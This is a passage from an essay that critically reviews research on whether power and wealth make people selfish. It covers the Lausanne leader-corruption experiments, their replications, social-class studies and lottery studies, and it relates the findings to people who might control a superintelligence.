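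Wei and Jiao also compared feeling powerful with actually having power, as measured by rank, for example. Felt power accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in bold behaviour that the two together explained. Among people who felt equally powerful, those with more actual power behaved slightly more cautiously. This might be reassuring if controllers came to see their position as ordinary. But many of the underlying studies use questionnaires, so felt power may predict behaviour so well partly because people who think highly of themselves tend to describe themselves as both influential and outspoken.

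A meta-analysis can average out chance differences between studies, but it can't correct a fault they share. For example, the two original golf experiments had 82 people in total and found effects of 0.71 and 0.73. Cusack and colleagues tested 603 people and found an effect of 0.09, with an interval that included zero. When they combined the old and new data, the estimate about doubled to 0.19, and the interval barely excluded zero (0.001 to 0.38), even though the replications had more than seven times as many people as the original experiments. If journals had accepted the original experiments because their results were striking, the pooled estimate would be worse than the one from the replications alone.

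Most effects in the power literature haven't been tested in such a replication, which might have reduced the estimates. Wei and Jiao found little sign of publication bias, but one of their checks was the fail-safe number, which is how many unseen null results it would take to cancel the average effect. That number can be high even when the published effects are all too large. Pooling studies also doesn't add a neutral group to a donut study. The finding about emotion depends on statistical models of which things vary together, so it doesn't establish whether people act boldly because they feel good or feel good because they acted boldly and got away with it.

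### Do people who feel powerful help less?

Helping is a more direct test than mood or handwriting because it shows what people will do for someone else. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers and 14,871 people to study acts that benefit others, such as giving, helping and cooperating. All the studies had created a temporary sense of power through recall essays, assigned roles or other means.

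Overall, power had no significant effect. The average effect was −0.08 both in studies that observed behaviour and in studies that asked people about it, with intervals from about −0.3 to 0.15. The scale is nearly the same as *d*.

The effects behind that average vary widely, from −2.20, where power nearly eliminated generosity, to 1.89, where power greatly increased it. Some of this variation is chance, but the analysis estimates how much would remain if every study were infinitely large. That remaining variance is about 0.15 between effects within a paper and 0.31 between papers, which gives a standard deviation of √0.46, or 0.68. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between about −1.4 and 1.3, so the average is almost no help in predicting what the next experiment would find.

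Zhu and colleagues looked for conditions that could explain the spread, and found that it made a large difference whether other people could see the act. Power increased helping by 0.75 when others could see it but seemed to reduce helping by 0.37 when they couldn't, although the interval for the reduction just included zero. Power also increased helping, by 0.72, when the request stressed some benefit to the helper.

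This suggests that people who feel powerful are generous when an audience is watching, which seems to support accountability and would be worrying in controllers whom nobody could observe. But the result for visible acts rests on ten effects from four works. Four of the ten, including the three largest, come from a thesis and an article whose experiments have the same group sizes and the same percentages of women, so the analysis may include the same people twice. Its appendix also lists more than a dozen negative effects with intervals that lie wholly above zero. These may only be printing errors, but if some of the signs used in the analysis are wrong, the averages are wrong too.

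*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025) compares power with status, which is the respect a person has from others. It tries to separate generosity from showing off by concentrating on acts that do nothing for the helper's own status, and it reports that a rise in power promotes such acts more than a rise in status does. Together with the wide spread in the meta-analysis, this finding makes it hard to defend a general rule that power reduces kindness. It doesn't establish the opposite rule, because it doesn't show how either power or status compares with an ordinary position.

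Nearly all this research concerns how the powerful treat people below them, or people in general. A superintelligence might answer to a small group, whose members would also have to deal with each other. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. More than four-fifths created the power artificially, for instance with an essay or an assigned role, and just four included powerful people dealing with other powerful people. Feenstra and colleagues think the powerful could treat each other badly, because they compete for the same prizes, or well, because they may see themselves as a group and look after each other. Only one of the four could compare how the powerful treated each other with how they treated the powerless, and its 117 participants were split across 18 conditions, with six or seven people in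 each.

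## Leaders who could enrich themselves: the Lausanne corruption experiments

Four researchers based in Lausanne gave some students control over other students' pay and let them keep whatever they took. These students could gain real money by being selfish, unlike people who only write an essay about having power.

The Lausanne experiments used versions of the dictator game, which economists designed to measure generosity. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another player, who can't refuse the split or take revenge. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it, so anyone who gives some away must have another reason, such as kindness, a sense of fairness or worry about looking greedy.

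Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, changed the game so that leaders who took more for themselves also shrank the group's total. For Study 1 they recruited 478 business students and drew 162 leaders at random. Each leader made one anonymous decision about her own pay and that of her followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some had three options and others had a fourth, the "very antisocial" one in the last row. The amounts are in points:

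| Option | Leader | One follower | Group total | Each of three followers | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 | 190 | 790 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 420 | 210 | 840 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 400 | 170 | 780 |
| Very antisocial | 370 | 10 | 380 | 130 | 760 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. When a leader with one follower chose the antisocial option over the default, she gained 50 points, or $2.80, and her follower lost 60 points, or $3.36, so together they were 56 cents poorer. With three followers, she gained the same $2.80, but each follower lost only $1.12. The very antisocial option gave her an extra $8.40. In every version, the leader gained five points for every six that the followers lost, so more power never made selfishness more efficient.

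Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 per cent chance of choosing an antisocial option. Having three followers raised the chance to 61 per cent, having a fourth option raised it to 59 per cent, and having both raised it to 78 per cent. Leaders were assigned their level of power at random, so these differences can't be explained by the kind of people who ended up with more of it.

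### More power or more temptation?

Bendahan and colleagues define power as having choices and having people who are subject to them. They checked that their game captured this by describing it to 90 other students, who rated a leader with three followers and four options as about one point more powerful, on a seven-point scale, than a leader with one follower and three options. But each increase in a leader's power also made selfishness more attractive, which might explain the results even if power did not change the leader.

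When a leader has more followers, each of them loses less. A leader who would never take more than two dollars from any one person would refuse the antisocial option if it took $3.36 from a single follower, but accept it if it took $1.12 from each of three, even though her principle had not changed. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and defend their design by comparing it to the way leaders raid the public purse at little cost to each taxpayer. The comparison is good, and it applies even more strongly to anyone in control of a superintelligence, who could take a fortune from billions of people without making any of them noticeably poorer. But it concerns the opportunities that power brings, not its effect on a person's values.

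The fourth option raised the reward. Bendahan and colleagues had a formal model of how power might corrupt, in which a leader's satisfaction is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far she tilts the split in her favour, and *l* is the money she gains from each step. The group accepts a tilt of up to *n*. Each step past *n* makes her feel guilt *c*(*p*), which depends on her power *p*. She goes past *n* only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). The model assumes that guilt falls as power grows, so a powerful leader may go past *n* when a weaker one would not.

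In this model, guilt rises in proportion to the amount taken. If a leader's guilt outweighs her gain at each step, a larger prize won't tempt her, and only a drop in guilt can explain why she gives in. But people may feel much of their guilt for taking anything at all. Suppose a leader counts each point her follower loses as half a point of her own, and feels a further 40 points' worth of guilt for being greedy at all. The antisocial option is then worth 50 − 30 − 40 = −20 points to her, so she refuses it. The very antisocial option is worth 150 − 90 − 40 = 20 points, so she takes it, even though her values haven't changed.

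Study 1 can't distinguish these explanations because each leader made only one choice, and nobody measured guilt.

### Leaders who broke their own rule

Study 2 followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the prosocial option and 3 per cent the antisocial one. The researchers told everyone the result, so future leaders knew what the group expected. Most of them had given the same answer themselves.

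After excluding people with missing data, Bendahan and colleagues had 240 students, of whom 168 served as leaders. Each leader made fifteen decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third, while the other 96 continued as before. In the third stage, the more powerful leaders could gain an extra $3 per decision, and the others $1.

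The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage was:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

The rise in the second stage, when leaders gained only followers, was small and just missed statistical significance. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when the prize was bigger.

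Of the leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of those who gained none. Extra power made broken promises more common, but students with one follower and a dollar to gain often broke them too. Perhaps many had stated a principle when it cost them nothing and dropped it when keeping it meant earning less. That looks more like disinhibition, or a simple response to incentives, than a change in what they wanted.

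Leaders whose power stayed the same didn't become more selfish over the fifteen decisions. If exercising power alone slowly changed people's values, their behavior should have changed, though a laboratory session may be far too short for that. The researchers didn't run a fourth stage in which they took the extra power away, which would have tested whether the selfishness persisted.

The researchers had also given the students a personality test seven weeks earlier. Students who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power seemed to increase their selfishness about as much as anyone else's. Bendahan and colleagues concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders from corruption". However, honest leaders still tended to make fewer selfish choices in the last stage, because they had started from a lower level. The correlation between honesty and the number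 of selfish choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

The researchers measured testosterone in leaders' saliva. Gaining power increased selfish choices among leaders with low and high levels, but the estimated effect was more than twice as large among those with high levels. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women on average, so the result depends on how well the analysis separated the hormone from other differences between men and women. Testosterone levels also weren't randomly assigned, so the hormone may only accompany whatever makes some people more susceptible to power.

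### A partial replication

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) describes a near repeat of Study 1 at another European university. The researchers used the same point values, paid in euros, and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Between learning their options and choosing one, the leaders answered questions about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers.

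The share of leaders who chose either antisocial option in each experiment was:

| Followers | Options | Lausanne | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The effect of the fourth option appeared again, with about 51 per cent of leaders who had it choosing selfishly, compared with 25 per cent of those who didn't. The effect of extra followers disappeared, with 36 per cent of leaders choosing selfishly when they had three followers and 39 per cent when they had one. So the Lausanne effect that was replicated is the one that a bigger prize explains best. Even this effect was no longer significant when the researchers put back fourteen leaders whom they had excluded because their groups were too small for anonymity. The researchers suggested that leaders may restrain themselves when they can tell who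 their followers are.

In their answers about the dilemmas, leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good than leaders with fewer followers, by about 0.45 standard deviations. This is a more interesting hint of value change than any choice about money, because the leaders had nothing to gain from a doctor's imaginary decision. But the researchers had expected both kinds of power to reduce principled reasoning and to increase selfish choices. Only two of those four effects appeared, which makes a chance finding more likely, so the change in reasoning needs its own replication.

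Nobody appears to have repeated Study 2, on which the findings about honesty and testosterone rest.

### Does power amplify what is already there?

Many psychologists think that power makes people act more like themselves. If so, power widens the gap between honest and dishonest leaders, and may even improve the honest ones. A different claim is that power corrupts everyone by a similar amount, in which case both kinds of leader get worse and the gap between them stays about the same.

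Bendahan and colleagues had expected honesty to protect leaders partly because of an earlier study, *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues. It looked at moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. People with a weak moral identity were more prone to behave selfishly when they had power. The Lausanne results for honesty don't fit this pattern, though those for testosterone do. But honesty and moral identity are different traits, since a person can be honest out of habit without thinking of honesty as part of who they are.

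Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues tested amplification by changing what people were thinking just before they felt powerful. Lamprinakos describes two experiments in a summary of the 2024 paper for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In the first, students listed either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, recalled having high or low power, and then said whether they intended to cheat on their partners. In the second, online workers did the same two exercises and then reported how many problems they had solved, with up to $4 for good scores. Recalling having power increased cheating among those who had listed positive thoughts and reduced it among those who had listed negative ones.

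Lamprinakos proposes that power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking, and so act on it. If so, a controller who took charge of a superintelligence while thinking hard about the duties of rulers might become more scrupulous, at least for a while. But the experiments relied on the recall essay, which has done badly in large replications, and participants' thoughts came from an exercise a few minutes earlier. The results therefore don't establish that power strengthens a conviction someone has held for years. And if the explanation is right, power would make the controller trust later thoughts just as readily, including selfish ones.

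Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, tested whether power changed how people saw themselves. They measured testosterone in about 200 volunteers and told each one that they had the best leadership score in their group. They then told a randomly chosen half that they would be the boss of a group task, with the right to give orders and divide the rewards. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. The volunteers filled in questionnaires while waiting for the task, which never took place.

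Among volunteers with high testosterone, the prospective bosses felt more entitled to special treatment and agreed more with statements such as "There is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for one of your subordinates' ideas". Power had no such effect among volunteers with low testosterone. Power also did not make people in general think they were superior to others, which is how Kipnis had thought it corrupts.

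A growing sense of entitlement would be close to value change, because it alters what people think they deserve, but the evidence is thin. The effect of power on entitlement did not differ significantly between people with high and low testosterone (*p* = 0.09), although its effect on attitudes to misusing power did (*p* = 0.04). The volunteers also only reported their attitudes to misusing power, and had no power that they could misuse.

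This study also confirms the Lausanne finding less clearly than it seems to, because the two groups of researchers were asking somewhat different questions about testosterone. Mead and colleagues compared men with other men and women with other women. Bendahan and colleagues had rejected that method because it treats a woman whose testosterone is high for a woman as equivalent to a man whose testosterone is high for a man.

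Amplification, which the 2025 meta-analysis also supports, would strengthen the case for vetting future controllers. If the Lausanne result for honesty is right, vetting would still select people who start out less selfish, but it wouldn't slow any later increase in their selfishness.

### Managers who shared their clues

Selfishness can also mean withholding information. In *When those who know do share*, Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019) expected powerful people to share less of what they knew. In their first experiment, each student learned that they would be either a worker or a manager who would direct and evaluate two workers. The student then played a supposedly unrelated game about a monk's buried treasure. They had a letter with twelve pieces of information, including three important ones that nobody else had, and decided how much to share with the owners of two other letters.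 Nobody could find the treasure unless people shared.

The first three experiments, with 123 to 185 participants each, largely matched the researchers' expectations. The researchers then ran two larger ones, with 323 and 547 participants, and registered their plans in advance. Across all five experiments and 1,305 people, they found little or no evidence that power reduced sharing. Telling people to find the solution together as a group helped, whether or not they had power.

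The game may have given people too little reason to be selfish, since a clue about a monk's treasure is less tempting than cash. Still, power alone didn't produce the selfishness the researchers had predicted. If they had stopped after three experiments, they could have published the results as modest further support for the idea that power corrupts.

### Strict with others, lenient with themselves

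Small samples are also the main weakness of *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), a famous paper on double standards that reported five experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 61 students recalled having high or low power. Half of them then rolled dice in private and reported the result, which decided how many lottery tickets they got. Those who had recalled high power claimed more tickets. The other half judged whether it was acceptable to inflate travel expenses. Those who had recalled high power were somewhat stricter, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

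The experiment couldn't identify any individual hypocrite, even though the powerful seemed to condemn cheating and then cheat. The students who condemned cheating and those who cheated were different people, and they faced different kinds of cheating.

In the next three experiments, 172 students judged speeding, hiding income from the tax office or keeping an abandoned stolen bike. Some imagined doing it themselves, and others imagined someone else doing it. Powerful students were more lenient about their own offences than about other people's, whether they had played a prime minister directing civil servants, written the recall essay or found power words in a puzzle. Powerless students showed no such bias. But the speeding experiment had only about ten people in each condition, and its result just missed significance.

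In the last experiment, students who recalled power that they believed they had a right to were again harder on others, while those who recalled power they had no right to were harder on themselves. Lammers and colleagues thought this was because people who believe they deserve power also believe they may bend the rules. If this is right, controllers who thought they had earned a superintelligence by building it might be more prone to double standards than those who felt they had it by luck. A larger experiment would have to confirm the effect before anyone relied on it.

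A more serious worry about the paper was that its second author, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, turned out to have faked research. Three committees examined 137 of his publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of them, wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that 55 were fraudulent, with serious evidence of fraud in another 10. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the 55 dated from his time at Groningen and Tilburg, and he was at Tilburg when the hypocrisy paper came out.

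The paper does not seem to have been one of them. Joris Lammers, its first author, posted a list on his university web page of the papers he wrote with Stapel that were definitely free of Stapel's fraudulent data. *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), in Tilburg's university newspaper Univers, compared this list with Stapel's publications and found one joint paper missing, which was about power and income, not hypocrisy. Lammers has also said that the inquiry cleared the hypocrisy paper. This is good reason to treat the data as real, but a fraud inquiry doesn't test whether a result would replicate with new students.

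### Do the powerful stop caring what others think?

Lammers and colleagues explained the powerful students' leniency towards themselves partly as disinhibition. They argued that other people's disapproval normally keeps selfishness in check, and that people who feel powerful are less sensitive to it.

The idea that power makes people care less about their reputation can't explain much of what happened in Lausanne. The leaders there were anonymous, so even those with little power had hardly any reputation to protect. The idea also fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' finding that power increased helping when others could see it, although that finding rested on few studies.

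Imada's *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation* (2022), a doctoral thesis of fourteen studies, tested more directly whether power makes people care less about their reputation. Three experiments tried to make people feel powerful through essays or similar exercises, and this did not reduce their concern for their reputation. Some replications suggest that such exercises barely change people's sense of power, and if so, the null result is weaker evidence than it appears. The other person's power mattered more. In economic games played in groups with a hierarchy, people worried more about their reputation, and cooperated more, with members who ranked above them than with equals or lower-ranked members.

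Imada also found that people were more generous to higher-ranking members of their own group than to outsiders, but treated lower-ranking members no better than outsiders. On this account, people behave well towards those who have power over them, and feeling powerful need not make them care less about their reputation. The sole controller of a superintelligence would have nobody of higher rank, and so would lack this reason to behave well.

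## Expensive cars and lottery wins: does wealth make people selfish?

Rich people need other people's goodwill less than poor people do. They can pay a babysitter instead of asking a neighbour, and quit when a boss is unpleasant. If people behave well mainly towards those who have some power over them, as Imada's games suggest, then money might make them behave worse. Psychologists have therefore studied wealth as a stand-in for power. Differences in wealth are often very large and can last for decades, unlike the differences in power created in a laboratory.

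Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, set out the usual reasoning, which is that people with little money face more threats and know they have to rely on others, so they pay more attention to other people and help them more. This is close to the approach-inhibition theory of power, and Dacher Keltner helped develop both.

Wealth is a flawed stand-in in one important way, because it gives independence but doesn't in itself give command over others. A retired dentist with two million in the bank can ignore her neighbours, but she can't dock their pay or have them arrested. Kipnis's managers were in the opposite position, since they could dock pay but still depended on the experimenter. Rich people can gain command by hiring others, but studies of wealth rarely record whether anyone obeys them. Many also combine wealth, education and occupation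 into a single measure of "social class", and education may itself affect behaviour.

### Seven studies, seven successes

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence. It reported seven studies, all of which found that people of higher class behaved worse. The last column of the table below shows how many standard errors each main result was from zero, where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance.

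| Study | People | Behaviour | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 drivers | Cutting in at a four-way stop | 2.00 |
| 2 | 152 drivers | Not stopping for a pedestrian | 2.05 |
| 3 | 105 students | Saying they would act unethically | 2.05 |
| 4 | 129 students | Taking sweets meant for children | 3.18 |
| 5 | 108 adults online | Hiding the truth in an imagined negotiation | 2.39 |
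| 6 | 195 adults online | Overstating dice scores | 1.98 |
| 7 | 90 adults online | Accepting misconduct at work, with or without praise of greed | 2.34 |

In the driving studies, observers near a road in the San Francisco Bay Area rated each car's status from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance. At the pedestrian crossing, each step up this scale raised the odds that the driver would fail to stop by almost half. But only 13 cars were in the top category and five in the bottom. A car is also a poor guide to its owner's wealth, and a rich driver who ignores a pedestrian may be less worried about the fine.

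Only Study 4 tried to change people's sense of their own social class. Students compared themselves with either the poorest or the richest people in America, and the experimenter then left them alone with a jar of sweets meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those who had compared themselves with the poorest took 1.17 sweets on average, and those who had compared themselves with the richest took 0.60. Like many experiments on power, this one had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because thinking about the very rich made students more restrained.

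Piff and colleagues thought higher-class people behaved worse because they viewed greed more favourably. In Study 7, they asked some people to list three benefits of greed and others to list three things they did on an average day. In the group that listed everyday activities, higher-class people were more willing to accept misconduct such as taking bribes, but lower-class people were just as willing in the group that listed benefits of greed. If this held up, it would suggest that wealth and bad behaviour go together because rich people have different attitudes, but it wouldn't show that wealth caused those attitudes.

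Gregory Francis, a psychologist, objected in a 2012 letter, *Evidence that publication bias contaminated studies relating social class and unethical behavior*. His argument was that seven successes out of seven were too many. If a true effect lies exactly two standard errors from zero, a study has only about an even chance of finding it significant, because luck will push the result below the threshold almost half the time. Taking each of the seven results at face value, the chance that all would succeed is roughly:

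0.52 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.89 × 0.67 × 0.51 × 0.65 ≈ 0.03

So even if every effect were real and as large as reported, a team would get seven successes only about 3 per cent of the time. More likely, some unsuccessful studies or analyses went unpublished.

Piff and colleagues replied that such calculations are faulty when they estimate each study's chance of success from the results of the same few studies. This objection is reasonable because those results are noisy. If the true effects were all three standard errors from zero, each study would have an 85 per cent chance of success, and all seven would succeed about a third of the time. But the results should then have scattered around three standard errors, and four of the seven were within 0.1 of two. This makes the reply hard to accept, although we can't tell from the pattern how large the true effects are.

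### Repeating the studies

Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, repeated Study 7 four times with 941 people in total. As in the original, listing the benefits of greed generally made people more willing to accept misconduct. But higher-class people were not more willing than others in any of the four replications, and in the first they were significantly less willing. The replications also did not support the claim that praising greed closes a gap between the classes. Combining them with the original gave an estimate of −0.01 for this effect, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.05, compared with −0.24 in the original alone.

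The driving studies did not replicate either. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) registered their plans in advance, repeated both studies, and found no sign that drivers of higher-status cars behaved worse. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), they returned to Berkeley and crossed the road 394 times, and 43.6 per cent of cars failed to stop. They also watched 683 cars to see whether the drivers cut in on others. Both samples were about two and a half times as large as the originals. Members of the team had already failed to find the effect in Maastricht, Aachen and Rotterdam.

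An Austrian replication, *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023), found no significant link between the price of a car and whether its driver stopped, among 374 drivers at a marked crossing. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the confidence interval just includes the original study's estimate. In a second study, researchers observed 365 drivers at an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy. About half stopped, and drivers of expensive cars were as likely to stop as drivers of cheap ones.

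Streetsblog California's *Study Car Sticker Price Is a Predictor of Driver Aggression Towards Walkers* (2020) describes a later study, in Las Vegas, that did find drivers of more expensive cars less likely to yield to pedestrians. The pedestrians had to cross four wide lanes, which encourage drivers to go fast. Car price may matter on some roads, but the effect disappeared at the original site, so it is weak evidence about the character of rich people.

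*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) retested one of the laboratory studies, Study 5, in a far larger survey of 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Participants imagined hiring someone for a job that would soon disappear and said how likely they were to admit this if asked. Higher-class people were slightly more honest in all four countries, although the Swiss difference was not quite significant. The effects were equivalent to correlations of about 0.03 in three countries and 0.12 in India. The negotiation was imaginary, so people may have given the answer that made them look good.

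Batruch and colleagues did find that higher-class people felt more entitled to special treatment in the United States, France and India, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.25. In Switzerland they felt less entitled. Narcissism also rose with class in the first three countries. Compassion hardly differed, and the only significant difference, about 0.03, was in the American sample. So in most of these countries, better-off people thought more of themselves but were no more willing to deceive others. This suggests that people who feel entitled, like some of the prospective bosses Mead and colleagues studied, can still behave about as well as anyone else, at least in an imagined negotiation.

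Batruch and colleagues did find a class difference when they gave Americans and Indians a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In both countries, higher-class people were more willing to make the sacrifice. An earlier experiment had found that richer people took more money from one stranger to give a larger sum to three others, unless they had first imagined how that stranger would feel. Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated this experiment with 226 people and then with 295 in *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*. The first attempt did not reproduce the result, but the second matched the original pattern. The combined data were consistent with anything from almost no effect to a sizeable one. Taking from one person to help three isn't selfish, since the person deciding gains nothing. But the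 controllers of a superintelligence would often face choices of this kind and would seldom have to meet the people who lost out.

These replications have not always changed how scholars describe the evidence. The entry *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists two failed replications and the mixed result from Balakrishnan and colleagues. Yet Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review published seven months after Jung's replications, still states as fact that higher-class people are more likely to break traffic laws, lie and cheat. Tobore lists this among the effects of power, and so treats owning an expensive car as a form of power over others.

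### Letters for Joost

Surveys have often suggested that richer people are more generous. Korndörfer and colleagues, using mostly German and American data, found that people of higher social class gave, volunteered and helped more. But surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and a hundred-euro donation is a smaller share of a millionaire's wealth than of a cleaner's.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They chose 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with about €27,000, in a Dutch city. Someone in a postal uniform put a letter for a man called Joost in each household's mailbox, as if by mistake. The envelope was thin enough for anyone to read the card inside, in which Joost's grandfather said he had enclosed money for him. Some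 envelopes held a banknote, and others held a bank-transfer card for the same amount that only Joost could use. The households did not know they were in an experiment.

| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Both combined | 81% | 38% |

Keeping a transfer card saved a household the few minutes needed to post it but brought no other benefit. The poor's need for the money in the envelope therefore can't explain why they were 38 percentage points less likely than the rich to return a card. Poor households were 20 points less likely to return cash than a card. Rich households were 9 points less likely, a difference that could have been due to chance.

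Andreoni and colleagues then looked at financial pressure, which can distract people from small favours such as returning a letter, even when they have nothing to gain by keeping it. Most Dutch people receive wages or benefits near the end of the month. With each week after payday, poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter, while rich households showed no such decline. After the researchers adjusted for financial pressure and distance to a mailbox, the gap between rich and poor households in returning the cards was 31 percentage points.

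One explanation for the other 31 comes from an earlier version of the paper. *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017) fitted a model of people's motives and concluded that rich and poor cared equally about others, and that the poor behaved less generously only because they had less money and more stress. The 2021 version more cautiously says that wealth, education or social status could each be responsible. That caution seems right, because the model had only four kinds of envelope to work with, and the last week before payday included only about ten poor households for each type of content. In the 2017 analysis, the decline after payday also appeared for the cards but not for the cash. The researchers suggested that people short of money put off posting a card because it seemed unimportant, but the difference could also be noise.

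Some simpler explanations did not fit the evidence. Poor households checked their mail often, and most knew how to return a letter. When the researchers offered €20 for posting an envelope, 60 per cent of poor households and 69 per cent of rich ones posted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rich households were less likely to post a letter for their own profit than to return Joost's card.

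Nobody was watching when the rich households did this small favour, so they weren't showing off. Still, giving up a stranger's €20 is hardly a sacrifice for a millionaire, and the experiment doesn't show how the same people would behave if the temptation were large enough to matter to them. It also doesn't show that wealth made them considerate, because considerate and well-organised people may be more likely to become rich.

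### Wealth by luck

Lotteries largely remove this last problem, because only chance decides who wins among people with the same number of tickets. They resemble the imaginary draw for Dorn's job, except that the prize is money rather than authority.

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. This seemed to be mainly because they were happier with their finances. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller, so wealth doesn't seem to transform people emotionally.

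Winners' satisfaction is little guide to what they want. Their work is a better clue, because someone whose goals had changed completely might abandon an old career. Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) that Swedish winners had a modest but lasting drop in earnings from work after their win. Most people's working lives apparently went on much as before, although some may have kept the same job for new reasons.

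Political attitudes are closer to values, and there is some sign that winning money changes them. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green surveyed 342 American lottery winners for *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006). Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of government did not clearly differ. A winner who starts to dislike inheritance tax may have the same values as before but more to lose from the tax, much as Dorn might behave differently because his incentives changed.

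In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British people before and after lottery wins and found a broader shift. Winners tended to move towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian, especially after larger wins. If people come to think inequality is fairer once they have benefited from it, their moral judgement has changed and not just their vote. But most of these wins were small, and I would not expect a few hundred pounds to change anyone's view of justice very much. The survey also did not record how many tickets people bought, so differences between frequent gamblers and other people may affect the result.

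*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), by Ryan Dwyer and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured generosity more directly. Two hundred people in seven countries each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 of it in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post about their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both halves were about equally generous. This counts against the suggestion in Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis that people who feel powerful help mainly when others can see them. However, the private group knew that researchers would learn how they used the money, and people who have just received a large gift may feel obliged to share some of it.

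Nothing in these studies suggests that people become cruel when their material worries end. The payday result even gives some support to the view that security improves character, since people under less financial pressure seemed more willing to do a stranger a favour. But that benefit would come from relieving poverty, and the people likely to control a superintelligence may have had no money worries for years. Lottery winners also still answer to courts, employers and friends, and they gain no way to silence anyone who objects to what they do.

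## Zambian candidates who barely won or barely lost

Winning an election by a handful of votes is largely luck, like winning a lottery, but it gives the winner authority over other people. Researchers have used close elections to study how office affects the people who hold it.

Comparing all winners with all losers would not answer that question. Suppose candidates in an invented country play a game in which they can repay a favour with money, and that holding office makes them return 4 percentage points more of it. Suppose also that popular candidates were more generous to begin with, perhaps because repaying favours wins votes, so that each extra point of winning margin goes with another 0.2 points returned. The gap between winners and losers then depends on how close their elections were:

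| Winning or losing margin | Gap due to popularity | Gap due to office | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 point | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |

In landslides, two-thirds of the gap reflects the kind of person who wins. In the closest races, less than a tenth does. A method called regression discontinuity takes this to its limit. Researchers plot behaviour against the margin, fit one line to the winners and another to the losers, and measure the jump between the two lines where the margin is zero:

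effect of office = winners' predicted behaviour at zero − losers' predicted behaviour at zero

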